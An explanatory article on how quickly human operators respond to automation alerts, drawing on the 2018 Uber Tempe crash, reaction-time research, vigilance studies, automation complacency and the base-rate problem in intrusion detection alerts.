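# How long people take to respond to automation alerts, and what this means for human sign-off on machine-speed defense

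## What operators supervise and how their response times are measured

Automated systems fly aircraft, run power stations, drive cars and defend computer networks while people supervise them. When such a system meets something it cannot handle, it usually gives an alert, which is any signal meant to get a person's attention, and the person must then respond. The response time is the interval between a stated starting event and a stated human action. Designers need to know it because it limits how much they can safely leave to the supervisor. The figure depends heavily on which event and which action a researcher picks, as a fatal crash in Arizona illustrates.

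### One crash, several response times

On the evening of March 18, 2018, a test car belonging to Uber's Advanced Technologies Group was driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, at about 45 mph, with one operator in the driver's seat. Uber's procedures required her to monitor the road and the automation, to keep her hands hovering above the wheel and her foot above the brake, and to take over in an emergency. The car hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk.

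The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data and cameras. Radar detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact. The software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object, and each time it discarded the record of her earlier movement, so it failed to predict her path. It registered an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had built in a one-second pause before any emergency response because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The alert to the operator sounded only when the pause ended, 0.2 seconds before impact. The operator had been looking down toward her phone for about five seconds, but had raised her eyes before the alert. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car struck the pedestrian and braked 0.7 seconds after impact.

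Subtracting these times from one another gives eight different answers to how long she took to respond:

| Start of timing | Until she steered | Until she braked |
|---|---|---|
| Radar detects the pedestrian | 5.58 s | 6.3 s |
| Software registers an emergency | 1.18 s | 1.9 s |
| Operator looks up | about 1 s | about 1.7 s |
| Alert sounds | 0.18 s | 0.9 s |

When she responded 0.18 seconds after the alert, she was almost certainly reacting to the road, because she had looked up about 0.8 seconds before the alert sounded. The figure alone would suggest an extremely fast reaction to the alert. The 5.58 seconds include both the time she was not looking and the time she needed to respond once she was looking.

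How much time the operator had also depends on when the measurement starts. A time budget is the time between an alert and the last moment when a response can still help. In Tempe, the budget was 0.2 seconds, too short for a person to respond. The NTSB nevertheless found that an attentive operator would likely have had enough time to avoid the crash or reduce its force. That finding concerns the seconds when the pedestrian was visible, and it assumes an operator who was watching the road without being prompted.

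### Supervisory control

The operator's job was supervisory control, in which automation runs a process and a person monitors it, sets its goals and intervenes when needed. Sheridan and Hennessy (1984), in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, compare this to managing people, where a supervisor gives general directives and the staff turn them into detailed actions and report back in summary form. Their strict definition covers systems in which a computer closes the control loop itself, repeatedly sensing and acting under a blanket authorization from the person, who sets the initial conditions and occasionally adjusts them. Their broader definition also includes computers that only condense data for display, or that turn a command into detailed control actions without immediate feedback. The strict kind matters most for response times, because the process keeps running whether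 or not the person has decided what to do.

Sheridan and Hennessy describe the supervisor's work as a cycle of five steps: planning, instructing the computer, monitoring it, intervening when necessary, and learning from the experience. In an account published by the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society (HFES), Sheridan adds a sixth step, diagnosing the problem, between monitoring and intervening. This step matters for response times because a person can notice a fault at once and still need a long time to work out what it is.

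A complex system produces more events than one person can follow, and a single supervisor may oversee many subsystems at once. Sheridan and Hennessy therefore want the system to alert the supervisor to conditions that may need attention. Between alerts, little may happen. The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) described a growing class of jobs that carry "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do". The Tempe operator was on her second loop of a set route, and the car had been driving itself for about 19 minutes.

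### The stages of a response

Researchers divide the response to an alert into different steps. Stanton and Stammers (1994), in *Alarm initiated activities*, identified seven tasks in handling industrial plant alarms: observe, accept, analyse, investigate, correct, monitor and reset. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, list the steps for drivers as perceiving the signal, processing the information, selecting a response, getting hands and feet back into position, and acting. Eriksson, Petermeijer and colleagues give a similar sequence that begins when drivers shift their gaze from whatever they were doing back to the road. The driving sequences end at the control input, while the alarm sequence continues because a plant operator still has to see whether the correction worked.

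Combining these schemes gives a sequence of six stages. A person has to notice the alert, believe it, understand what is happening, choose a response, act, and check the effect.

The driving schemes do not list belief as a separate stage, but it takes time. Sheridan and Hennessy explain that operators act on how trustworthy a system seems, whatever its actual reliability, and that those who doubt it may spend a lot of time checking its lower-level functions. Huang and Pitts, cited in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), note that drivers may also mistake a very early takeover request, the signal that they must resume control, for a false alarm.

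The stages can overlap. A driver may reach for the wheel while still working out what is wrong, and an operator may act on a first guess and then go back to investigating. The sum of stage times from separate experiments is therefore not a measured total response time.

### Where the timing starts and stops

Even a single well-run experiment can produce several response times, depending on which action is measured. *Automated driving, Requirements for drivers*, from the German insurers' accident research arm, UDV, reports an experiment with 60 people aged 20 to 76 in a static driving simulator. After a highly distracting drive, 90 percent of them had looked back at the road within 3 to 4 seconds of the takeover request. It took 6 to 7 seconds for the same share to have their hands on the wheel and feet on the pedals, and 7 to 8 seconds to switch off the automation, about twice as long as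 to look back at the road.

Driving researchers have mostly settled on takeover time, which runs from a takeover request, or a critical event on the road, to the driver's first deliberate control input. The international terminology standard ends the interval at the start of manual driving, which Liang and colleagues found researchers interpret in two ways. Some stop timing at the first physical sign that the driver is re-engaging, such as a hand on the wheel or the press of a button. Others wait for a conscious input, which they usually detect when the steering angle passes 2 degrees or the brake pedal passes 10 percent of its travel. Liang and colleagues prefer the second interpretation, partly because the time drivers needed to get their hands and feet ready hardly changed between scenarios in some earlier studies, so timing that stops there would miss much of the difference between easy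 and hard takeovers.

The starting point of the measurement causes just as much trouble. Zhang and colleagues excluded 16 reports in which drivers received more than one cue at different moments, because it was unclear which cue they had responded to. In one such experiment, drivers could see the obstacle three seconds before the takeover request, so a quick driver could take over before the request and have a negative response time. They excluded another 18 reports that defined takeover time differently or described the measurement unclearly. Of 299 reports that had looked relevant, 119 passed all the checks. Response times gathered from different papers without this kind of sorting are probably not comparable.

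A control input also does not mean that the person has dealt with the problem. The Tempe operator steered before impact, which counts as taking over by the usual criterion, but she did not prevent the crash. In a control room, the delay between acknowledging an alarm and correcting the fault can be far longer than the equivalent delay in a car.

### Why designers need more than the average

Most published figures are averages, which are a poor guide because response times are right-skewed, meaning that most fall in a fairly narrow band, with a long tail of slow ones. Nerves and muscles limit how fast a person can respond, but there is hardly any limit to how long someone can look elsewhere, misread a display or hesitate.

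Slow responses pull the mean above the median, the time by which half the people have responded. In 14 studies that reported both, Zhang and colleagues found that the mean was about 12 percent higher than the median. They also found that conditions with a longer mean had a wider spread. The correlation between the mean and the standard deviation (SD, the usual measure of spread) was 0.82. Conditions that slow the average response therefore tend to slow the slowest responses even more. Liang and colleagues warn that a time budget designed around the mean can leave slower drivers without enough time to avoid a hazard.

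A designer needs a high percentile instead, such as the time by which 95 or 99 percent of people have responded. Papers often omit it, but a reader can estimate it from the mean and SD by assuming that the times follow a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithms of the times form an ordinary bell curve. Two formulas give the variance σ² and the mean μ of that bell curve:

σ² = ln(1 + SD²/mean²)

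μ = ln(mean) − σ²/2

A given share of people will then have responded by time exp(μ + zσ), where z is 1.645 for 95 percent and 2.326 for 99 percent.

Liang and colleagues tabulate a 2016 experiment by Körber and colleagues in which young drivers with no other task took 3.52 seconds on average (SD 1.17 seconds) to respond to an audible takeover request in dense traffic. The formulas give σ² ≈ 0.105, so σ ≈ 0.324, and μ ≈ 1.206. The median is then 3.3 seconds, the 95th percentile about 5.7 seconds and the 99th about 7.1 seconds, twice the mean. If the time budget equals the mean, about 44 percent of responses come too late, compared with about 11 percent for a budget of 5 seconds and about 1 percent for 7 seconds.

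The lognormal shape is an assumption. Zhang and colleagues found that a lognormal curve fitted their data better than a normal one, but their data were averages from many experimental conditions, which are weaker evidence of how individual drivers vary within one condition. The choice of curve affects the 99th percentile more than the 95th. A normal curve with Körber's mean and SD gives a 95th percentile of 5.4 seconds and a 99th of 6.2 seconds. A lognormal curve with the same mean, and with the 12 percent gap between mean and median that Zhang and colleagues found, gives 6.9 and 9.6 seconds.

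Many of these experiments test about 20 people, too few to show much about how long the slowest one in a hundred would take. A mean response time also covers only the people who responded, so it leaves out anyone who never noticed the alert.

### What happens when the response is late

The harm from a late response depends on what the automation does in the meantime. In Tempe it did very little. It delayed braking for one second, and when the operator had still not taken over, it sounded the alert and planned a gradual slowdown, because it was designed not to brake hard just to make a collision less severe.

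Designers can involve a person in an automated action in three main ways. The first is approval before action, or sign-off, in which the system proposes a step and waits until someone agrees. The second is a veto window, in which the system acts after a fixed delay unless a person stops it. Sheridan and Hennessy describe a similar arrangement in an old-fashioned elevator, whose doors close by themselves unless the operator sees a passenger coming and presses a button to open them. The third is review after action, in which the system acts at once and a person checks the result and corrects it if necessary. The nuclear plants that Sheridan and Hennessy describe come close to this in extreme conditions, when electronics trigger the main safeguards and the human supervisor takes the follow-up steps.

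Suppose 11 percent of responses miss the deadline, as in the 5-second example. With sign-off, 11 percent of the actions a person would have approved come too late to help. With a veto window, 11 percent of the mistaken actions a person would have stopped go ahead. With review after action, every mistaken action takes place, and the response time determines how long its effects last.

For a given alert and job, the relevant measure is the fraction of responses that arrive within the time budget. This applies both to a driver with a few seconds to respond and to a security analyst whose budget depends on how fast an attack does damage. Results for one budget do not transfer directly to another, because people who have more time also take longer to respond. In the experiments that Zhang and colleagues compared, drivers with a large time budget took 1.35 seconds longer on average than drivers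 with a small one.

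## The shortest time in which a person can respond

People respond faster when they have less time, but only down to a limit that neither training nor urgency can lower. A designer who knows this limit can rule people out for jobs that require a faster response. Psychologists have been measuring it since the nineteenth century, first with a single expected signal and later with several possible responses or a second task.

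### One expected signal

The simplest case has one signal and one response, such as pressing a button when a light comes on, and the delay between them is called the simple reaction time. Woods, Wyma and colleagues (2015), in *Factors influencing the latency of simple reaction time*, measured it in 1,469 New Zealanders aged 18 to 65, who pressed a mouse button whenever a bull's-eye pattern appeared on a screen. A new pattern appeared every 1 to 1.8 seconds, and everyone had 20 practice trials before the 120 measured trials. Participants took 231 milliseconds (ms) on average to respond.

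Some of that delay came from the equipment. Woods and colleagues put a light sensor on the screen and an electronic relay in place of the finger, and found that the monitor added 11 ms and the mouse about 7 ms. Without those delays the average was 213 ms. Earlier large studies on computers had reported averages from 233 to 397 ms. Woods and colleagues suspect that part of the difference came from hardware and software, which can add as much as 100 ms. *Methodological Problems With Online Concussion Testing* describes a test in which a machine of known speed replaced the person, and the touchscreen setup added about 400 ms, nearly twice the human reaction time. An operator who approves actions on a slow tablet could lose time in the same way.

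Age makes little difference. Reaction time rose by 0.55 ms per year, or 22 ms between the ages of 20 and 60. Woods and colleagues also used a separate finger-tapping test to estimate how long each person needed just to press the button. Subtracting this left about 131 ms for detecting the pattern, and that time did not change with age. Older people apparently saw the signal as quickly as younger ones but were slower to move. People also usually react a few tens of milliseconds sooner to a sound than to a light.

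Readiness affected response time more than a 40-year difference in age did. People took about 28 ms longer to respond when a pattern came after the shortest interval than when it came after the longest. They also failed to respond in time to about 3 percent of the patterns, even though the test lasted only four minutes and they had nothing else to do.

These times are longer when the response needs a larger movement, such as moving a foot between pedals rather than pressing a button with a finger. The machine may then take time to respond. Visual Expert, a practitioners' site on human factors, gives the example of a car, which keeps moving after the driver presses the brake.

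### Several possible responses

An operator usually has to choose what to do, and choosing takes longer the more options there are. *Information Theory and Cognition* describes an early demonstration from 1885, in which Merkel had people rest their fingers on ten keys and raise the finger that matched a numeral. William Hick later noticed that response times in Merkel's experiment grew with the logarithm of the number of options. In 1952 he reported the same pattern in his own experiments, which used up to ten lamps with a matching key to press for each.

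Ray Hyman extended the finding in 1953, with people who responded to lights by speaking. He varied how many lights there were, how often each came on and how strongly each depended on the one before. Average response time rose with the uncertainty about which light would come next, whichever of the three he changed. The result is now known as the Hick–Hyman law. For n equally likely options, one common form is:

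RT = a + b·log2(n + 1)

Here RT is the average response time, a is the part that does not depend on the number of options, and b is the extra time per bit. A bit is the uncertainty in one toss of a fair coin. Hick added 1 to n because the person must also allow for the possibility that no signal comes. *Probabilistic Decision Making with Spikes* notes that many later researchers leave out the 1 and use log2(n).

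Suppose a is 0.2 seconds and b is 0.15 seconds per bit. With seven options, log2(8) is 3, so the response takes 0.2 + 3 × 0.15 = 0.65 seconds. Three options would take 0.5 seconds and fifteen would take 0.8, so each rough doubling of the options adds 0.15 seconds. For four options, the formula gives 0.55 seconds. *Age-related slowing of response selection and production* reports that large studies of four-option tasks using similar methods found averages of 0.56 and 0.73 seconds, and again suggests that differences in equipment may explain the gap.

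When some signals are more likely than others, there is less uncertainty about which will appear. Two equally likely signals carry one bit of information each, but if one of them appears 90 percent of the time, the average falls to 0.47 bits. People then respond faster on average because they are ready for the common signal, but they respond more slowly to the rare one. The most serious alerts tend to be rare, so people are likely to respond to them more slowly.

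The slope b also depends heavily on how naturally the signals match the responses. *Age-related dedifferentiation of cognitive and motor slowing* describes a pilot experiment with six young adults. When they pressed the button that a light pointed out, each bit added 31 ms, close to the 27 ms found across nine earlier studies. When they pressed the button on the opposite side, each bit added 68 ms. Going from one button to eight therefore added about 0.09 seconds with the natural pairing and 0.2 seconds with the reversed one. Both slopes are well below the 0.15 seconds per bit in the worked example, which suits a less obvious pairing.

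Practice also reduces how much each additional option slows a response, though researchers disagree about how far. *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* cites experiments in which the number of options made no difference to well-trained people. But *The contribution of stimulus frequency and recency to set-size effects* notes that Hale still found a sizable effect after 5,000 trials and Hyman after 15,000. The type of task may explain some of the disagreement, because when signals are easy to match to responses, extra options add little delay for practice to remove. Few operators will get thousands of repetitions of a rare alarm, so it seems unwise to assume that practice will eliminate the delay.

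Laming's objection to Hick's theory is another reason not to apply a value of b from one console to another. Hick thought of the person as a communication channel with a fixed capacity. Laming, quoted in *Information-Theoretic Neural Decoding Reproduces Several Laws of Human Behavior*, objected that the theorem behind this idea depends on encoding many messages together, whereas people in these experiments respond to one signal at a time. If Laming is right, the formula can still fit the data, but b describes a particular task and not a general speed of human thought.

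### Two decisions at once

Operators often get a second signal while they are still dealing with the first. If the two come close together, the response to the second is delayed, even when both tasks are very easy. Telford described this delay in 1931 and called it the psychological refractory period. It can reach half a second or more with simple button presses, according to *Inter-Individual Differences in Executive Functions Predict Multitasking Performance* (2022).

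The best-known explanation is the central bottleneck model, which Welford advocated from 1952 and for which Pashler (1994), in *Dual-Task Interference in Simple Tasks*, assembled the evidence. It divides each task into perceiving the signal (A), choosing a response (B) and carrying it out (C). A person can perceive one signal while choosing a response to another, but can only choose one response at a time. The time from the second signal to the second response is then:

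RT2 = max(A1 + B1 − SOA, A2) + B2 + C2

The numbers 1 and 2 refer to the first and second tasks, and each letter stands for the duration of one stage. SOA (stimulus onset asynchrony) is the time between the start of the first signal and the start of the second. "Max" means the larger of the two values in brackets, and is needed because the second choice cannot begin until the person has finished the first choice and perceived the second signal.

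Suppose two alerts each have seven options, as in the earlier example, and perceiving takes 0.1 seconds, choosing 0.45 and pressing the key 0.1. Either alert alone would take 0.65 seconds. If both arrive together, the second response takes max(0.55, 0.1) + 0.45 + 0.1 = 1.1 seconds, because the person can't start choosing it until they have chosen the first. If the second alert arrives 0.2 seconds after the first, the response to it takes 0.9 seconds, and if it arrives at least 0.45 seconds after, there is no delay.

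Since C1 does not appear in the formula, a slow first movement should not delay the second response. Pashler and Christian tested this by having people press either one key or three keys for the first task. Three presses took 489 ms longer to complete than one, but delayed the spoken second response by only 64 ms. This fits the model fairly well, although Pashler concedes that the 64 ms may mean response selection does not account for all of the delay.

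Making an alert brighter or louder saves little time while someone is busy with another decision. If the second alert in the example is faint and takes 0.2 seconds to perceive instead of 0.1, the response still takes 1.1 seconds, because the person would have spent the extra time waiting anyway. Experiments have confirmed that dimming a signal delays the response less when the tasks overlap. Simplifying the first decision, however, speeds up both responses.

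Pashler reports that the bottleneck also delays retrieving things from memory, which suggests that an operator trying to recall a procedure would be slow to choose a response to a new alert. The bottleneck has little effect on recognizing a familiar signal, so a person may see the second alert and still be unable to act on it. In experiments from the 1960s, deciding not to respond to a signal slowed the next response considerably in some people and hardly at all in others.

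### The bottleneck in driving

Most of this evidence comes from artificial tasks, so Levy, Pashler and Boer tested braking, which people practice for years, in *Central interference in driving* (2006). Forty students in a driving simulator followed a car and braked as soon as its brake lights came on. Sometimes they also had to report whether a light or tone had occurred once or twice, by pressing a key or speaking. They braked 174 ms later when the two tasks coincided than when 350 ms separated them, according to *'Hands free' isn't mind free* (2006), a press release about the experiment. At 65 mph, a car travels about 16 feet during that extra delay. Tones and spoken answers delayed braking as much as lights and key presses did, so competition for the eyes or hands cannot be the whole explanation.

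Hibberd, Jamson and Carsten (2012), in *The existence and impact of the Psychological Refractory Period effect*, found a similar pattern with 48 drivers. Drivers took 1,096 ms on average to brake when the tasks coincided, and less time as the gap between the tasks grew to 350 ms, after which braking times leveled off. Unlike Levy and co-authors, they found that the type of second task mattered. Drivers braked in 1,052 ms on average after a visual task, compared with 921 ms after a sound and 903 ms after a vibration of the steering wheel. However, the difference was just as large when the tasks were a second apart, which the bottleneck cannot explain. Different drivers did each version, so some of the difference may come from the drivers themselves.

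Critics of the bottleneck model argue that people do the tasks one at a time by choice. *Sequential adjustments of task-pair control in dual-task contexts* (2025) describes accounts in which the bottleneck is a strategy rather than a fixed limit of the brain. The instructions in many experiments could encourage this strategy. Hibberd and colleagues, for example, told drivers to respond to the tasks in the order they came, which gave them a reason to hold back the second response.

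The evidence on practice is also mixed. Hibberd and colleagues describe the effect as resistant to practice, but in some laboratory experiments many training sessions reduced it to a small fraction of its original size, and a few people showed almost no delay. Those people usually practiced one fixed pair of tasks together, often responding to one by speaking and to the other by hand. The students in the 2006 experiment had practiced braking, but not while counting tones. Operators are probably closer to the students, since they cannot rehearse every pair of alerts that might coincide, so they are likely to be delayed whether the cause is structural or strategic.

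### Using the minimum in design

These results put the minimum response time at about 0.2 seconds for one expected signal, often 0.5 seconds or more for a choice between several responses, and around a second if the person must first finish another decision. The time available in Tempe was slightly shorter than the average person needs to press a button with a finger already in place.

A person may still be unable to do the job when given more than the minimum time. Even undistracted drivers in Körber's takeover experiment needed, on average, more than five times the 0.65 seconds in the seven-option example. Laboratory participants know that a genuine signal is coming and have been told how to respond, which removes most of the work of noticing, believing and understanding an alert. People take even longer when an event is unexpected or when they must return from another task.

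Reaction times measure how quickly a trained person presses a key in response to a known signal, without diagnosing anything. A security analyst could learn to click "approve" within half a second of every alert, but would have no time to look at the evidence. If an organization's records show approvals that fast, its analysts have probably decided in advance to approve whatever the system proposes.

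## Noticing an alert while attention is elsewhere

Reaction-time experiments test people who are waiting for a signal, but operators can miss a clearly visible or audible alert because their attention has faded after hours of watching or because they are absorbed in another task. People also check automation less carefully when it seems to work. If the automation fails without giving an alert, the operator has to notice the fault unaided.

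### Watching for rare signals

*Understanding vigilance and its decrement* recounts that in 1943 the British air force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why its airborne radar operators were missing German submarines. The operators were well trained and had every reason to pay attention, but they missed more signals the longer they had been on watch. In *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*, Shalev describes the test Mackworth built to study the problem. Participants watched a six-inch pointer move around a blank white surface in equal steps, one per second, and reported whenever it skipped a step. It did so 12 times in 20 minutes, or about once every 100 movements.

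Detections fell by about 10 percent in the first half hour and then more slowly for the rest of a two-hour session, according to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a review of research up to about 1991. In many later experiments with other tasks, this decline, called the vigilance decrement, was complete within 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it came in the first 15 minutes.

People also respond more slowly to the signals they do notice as a watch goes on. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) describes an early experiment in which response times rose during a watch of 40 to 50 minutes and fell again after an interruption. In another experiment, a 30-second pause every five minutes greatly reduced both the missed signals and the slowing.

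A break seems to restore attention better than encouragement does. Mackworth's participants recovered fully after half an hour's rest. They also improved sharply after a phone call urging them to try harder, but a warning to be on high alert at a particular time made no difference. The call may have helped more by interrupting the task than by encouraging them.

Researchers disagree about what declines. People may become worse at telling signals from harmless events, or they may want more evidence before reporting one. Detection rates alone cannot separate these explanations, as *Beyond detection rate* points out, so researchers also count false reports. Signal detection theory combines the two rates into a measure of sensitivity, d′:

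d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

The hit rate is the share of real signals that the person reports, and z converts a percentage into a distance along a bell curve, in standard deviations. Suppose an operator reports 84 percent of real signals and 16 percent of harmless events. The z values are about 1 and −1, so d′, the difference between them, is about 2. An hour later the operator reports 50 percent of real signals and 2.3 percent of harmless events. The z values are now 0 and about −2, so d′ hasn't changed. The operator can still tell real signals from harmless events as well as before, but is much less willing to report either.

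Experiments have found both patterns. In 1995 See and colleagues combined 138 experimental conditions from 42 studies and found that sensitivity fell in the vast majority. Thomson and colleagues later objected that people in many of these tasks give almost no false reports. A rate that starts near zero can hardly fall, so growing caution shows up only as missed signals, and the formula then gives a lower sensitivity even if sensitivity hasn't changed. Klein and Feltmate accept that this explains some of the findings but think dismissing them all goes too far. They also describe a reanalysis of a large data set in which the apparent loss of sensitivity turned out to be lapses, when people did not respond at all. Feedback might help an operator who has become too cautious, but one who has lapsed probably needs a stronger signal.

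Mackworth's signals were hard to see, whereas designers make alerts stand out so that people do not have to search for them. Security analysts must still search through many alerts, most of them false, to find the real attacks. *Mapping between cognitive theories and psycho-physiological models of attention system performance* describes this as monotonous work that demands sustained attention.

### Making alerts easier to notice

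People generally detect more signals by ear than by eye or through the skin, and *Vigilance and Target Detection* reports that their performance with sounds also declines less over time. Much of the difference between hearing and sight arises because people look away from the display. When they cannot avoid seeing it, they do about as well with visual signals as with sounds. People can also feel a vibration while looking elsewhere, although they did worse with signals to the skin than with sounds in these experiments.

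Giving the same signal as both a sound and a light works better than giving either alone. This could be partly because people get two chances to notice it. Someone who notices a light 70 percent of the time and a sound 80 percent of the time would notice at least one of them 94 percent of the time, if the two chances were independent. But the review attributes the advantage to the senses working together, not just to the second chance.

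People are also more likely to notice stronger and longer signals. In one experiment, making the sounds louder halfway through a session increased detections for the rest of it. Lengthening a signal improves detection up to about four seconds, though each extra second adds less than the one before. People concentrate on the parts of a display where signals usually appear, so they are more likely to miss a warning in a corner where signals are rare.

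People are faster and more accurate when signals are frequent and regular. Response times rise linearly with uncertainty about when the next signal will come, much as they rise with uncertainty about which signal it will be (the Hick–Hyman law). People who train with frequent signals also do better later, even if signals have become rare, which supports using practice alerts. But the more harmless events a display shows per minute, the more slowly and less accurately people detect real signals, even if the proportion of real signals stays the same. A console that displays every routine event may therefore cause people to miss important ones.

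### Alarms that people do not hear

People who are concentrating on something else may not notice a clearly audible sound. This is called inattentional deafness. *Why pilots don't always hear alarms*, an article in The Conversation, describes people who listened to Strauss's *Also sprach Zarathustra* and failed to notice an electric guitar solo in the middle of it. It also reports that in many aviation accidents the crew did not notice auditory warnings and persisted in their mistakes.

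The usual explanation for such accidents was that pilots had chosen to ignore the alarm, were knowingly taking a risk or had trouble hearing. Dehais and colleagues tested another explanation, inattentional deafness, in which pilots fail to notice an alarm because their attention is elsewhere. They studied 28 general aviation pilots in a simulated cockpit and presented the results as evidence of inattentional deafness in *Failure to Detect Critical Auditory Alerts in the Cockpit* (2014). More trustworthy alarms would help pilots who hear an alarm and dismiss it, perhaps because earlier ones were false, but not pilots who never notice it.

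This seems to conflict with the advantage of sound in vigilance experiments, but those participants were listening for the signals, while pilots are usually doing something else when an alarm sounds. *Busy and confused* cites evidence that heavy mental load and a large number of different alert sounds can each impair auditory attention, and pilots often face both at once. Vision may also dominate hearing through direct connections in the brain, an explanation that *Inattentional deafness to auditory alarms* investigated with 13 pilots in a motion simulator. If so, a demanding display could make an alarm harder to hear.

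Choosing different operators may not prevent missed alerts. *Does working memory capacity predict cross modally induced failures of awareness* (2015) found substantial rates of inattentional deafness during a visual task, but neither people's working memory nor their skill at the task predicted who would notice the sound. The experiment did not test trained operators responding to familiar alarms, so it is weaker evidence for that situation.

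### Failures that give no alert

People also miss problems because they rely on automation to find them, which is called automation complacency. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) presented the first experimental evidence of its effect on performance. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes a version of the experiment in detail. In a simple flight simulation, twenty-four adults tracked a target with a joystick and managed fuel by hand while the automation monitored four gauges. When a gauge drifted from its normal position, the automation usually turned on a red warning light and corrected the fault within four seconds. Sometimes it missed the fault and a green "OK" light stayed on. The participant then had to notice the gauge and press a key within 10 seconds of the start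 of the fault.

Each 10-minute block contained 16 faults. For some participants the automation caught the same number in every block, either 14 or 9. For the others it alternated between 14 and 9. After the fourth block, participants with the alternating automation caught more than 80 percent of the faults it missed. Those with constant automation caught far fewer, although both groups had done well when they monitored the gauges without automation. In the last 20 minutes the automation stopped working, and the constant group improved but still caught fewer faults than the other group.

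This result depended on people having other tasks to do. In the 1993 paper, Parasuraman and colleagues found that people who only had to monitor the gauges were very good at detecting failures, however reliable the automation was.

In the 1992 experiment, the reliability of the automation did not affect how fast people responded to the faults they noticed, so an investigator who looked only at response times would have seen no problem.

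The green light shows why silent failures are hard to catch. When there is no alert, the operator has to check whether all is well or the automation has missed a fault. A person who looks at a gauge every T seconds will catch about D/T of the faults that last D seconds, provided D is shorter than T and they recognize every fault they see. Looking every 20 seconds would catch half of the 10-second faults in this experiment. If a fault persists until someone finds it, the average delay is T/2. An analyst who checks a monitoring system every 30 minutes would discover that it had failed 15 minutes late on average, and would then still have to diagnose the problem. Control-room operators faced this kind of failure before the 2003 North American blackout, when their alarm system stopped working without warning.

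### Where the Tempe operator was looking

The Uber test car in Tempe gave no alert for most of the time one could have helped. Meanwhile, the operator was looking down toward her phone, which had been streaming a television show throughout the trip.

The NTSB found that she spent 34 percent of the 31.5 minutes the car was moving on public roads looking toward the bottom of the center console. In the last three minutes she looked down 23 times, including seven glances of at least three seconds and one of 6.9 seconds. On her first loop of the route, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds on the same stretch of road without harm.

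She did respond to an earlier alert. About 19 minutes before the crash, the system signaled that it was disengaging, and she took control three seconds later.

The NTSB also estimated how much time an attentive operator would have had. When radar first detected the pedestrian, the car was still in a curve, where drivers do not usually look beyond their own lane. The car reached the straight road 3.9 seconds before impact, with the pedestrian about 243 feet ahead and in a driver's normal field of view. An operator who braked fully within 1.9 seconds of reaching the straight could have stopped in time. Busy drivers in the simulator experiment by Hibberd and colleagues took about 1.1 seconds to brake for a car ahead. An operator who reacted that quickly could have looked away for only about 0.8 seconds after reaching the straight, and probably less, since the simulator drivers were expecting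 to brake.

An earlier alert might not have given this operator enough time to respond. Uber had turned off Volvo's built-in collision warning and automatic braking, partly because the two companies' radars could interfere with each other. In Volvo's simulations, the warning would have sounded 2.5 seconds before impact, less than the three seconds she had taken to respond to the disengagement. The automatic braking would have prevented the collision in 17 of 20 simulations without any action from her, and slowed the car to below 10 mph before impact in the other three.

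### Whether complacency is a fault

The NTSB called the operator's distraction a typical effect of complacency, which it defines as a drop in performance caused by inadequate monitoring. It named her failure to monitor the road and the automation as the probable cause of the crash, but also blamed Uber for doing too little to prevent complacency. Uber's supervisors rarely reviewed video from the cameras facing the operators.

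Moray and Inagaki objected in 2000 that a missed signal does not prove inadequate monitoring. Someone with several things to watch has to divide their attention, and will miss some signals even if they divide it as well as possible. To show complacency, researchers would need to work out how often a person should check the automation and then show that the person checked less often.

This objection partly applies to the gauge experiment. Participants had to supervise the automation, but their instructions were to focus on tracking and fuel management. To catch every fault, they had to check the gauges at least once every 10 seconds, or 60 times per block. With the more reliable automation, those 60 checks would have found only two faults that the automation had missed, so checking less often could have been sensible.

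Another result counts against the objection. The less reliable automation missed seven faults per block, so people who divided their attention sensibly should have checked it more often and caught a larger share of them. Parasuraman and colleagues found no significant difference in detection between participants whose automation was constantly high in reliability and those whose automation was constantly low. They suggest that people form an early, fixed view of automation that behaves consistently and then stop questioning it. However, the experiment had only 24 people in four subgroups, and it measured detections rather than how often people looked at the gauges.

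The Tempe operator was probably still at fault by Moray and Inagaki's standard, because five seconds was too long to look away in a car moving at 45 mph. But the standard also raises doubts about the job. She had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode, and she had to watch the road almost continuously for hazards that rarely came. Vigilance experiments suggest that even a conscientious operator would have become worse at spotting hazards within half an hour.

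## False alarms and the decision to respond, in hospitals and security centers

Someone who notices an alert still has to decide whether to believe it, which is hard when most earlier alerts were false. When a detector searches a large amount of normal activity for something rare, most of its alerts are usually false, even if the detector is very accurate.

### Why accurate detectors give mostly false alerts

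Suppose an organization's computers record one million events a day, such as logins and file transfers, and 20 of them are real attacks. A detector catches 99 percent of the attacks and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the harmless events. Each day it gives about 20 true alerts and 1,000 false ones, so any one alert has about a 2 percent chance of being true. This percentage is the positive predictive value (PPV), and Bayes' rule gives it directly:

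PPV = bh / (bh + (1 − b)f)

Here b is the base rate, the share of all events that are attacks (0.00002). The hit rate h is the share of attacks that cause an alert (0.99), and the false-positive rate f is the share of harmless events that cause one (0.001). Because attacks are so rare, the PPV depends far more on f than on h. Catching every attack would raise the PPV only from 1.94 to 1.96 percent. For half the alerts to be true, the detector would have to flag only about one harmless event in 50,000.

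People often use "false alarm rate" for both f, which is 0.1 percent in this example, and the share of alerts that are false, which is 98 percent.

In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson applied this argument to computer security. He imagined a site with a few dozen users, one million log records a day and two intrusions, each affecting ten records, which gives the same base rate as above. Treating every ten records as one event, he calculated that a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent would produce 100 false alarms a day and at most two true ones. At that rate, he thought, nobody would care when the alarm went off. He expected the problem to get worse because faster computers would produce more records without a matching rise in intrusions. However, automated attacks could increase the number of intrusions. If the organization in the first example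 faced 200 attacks a day instead of 20, the PPV would rise to about 17 percent.

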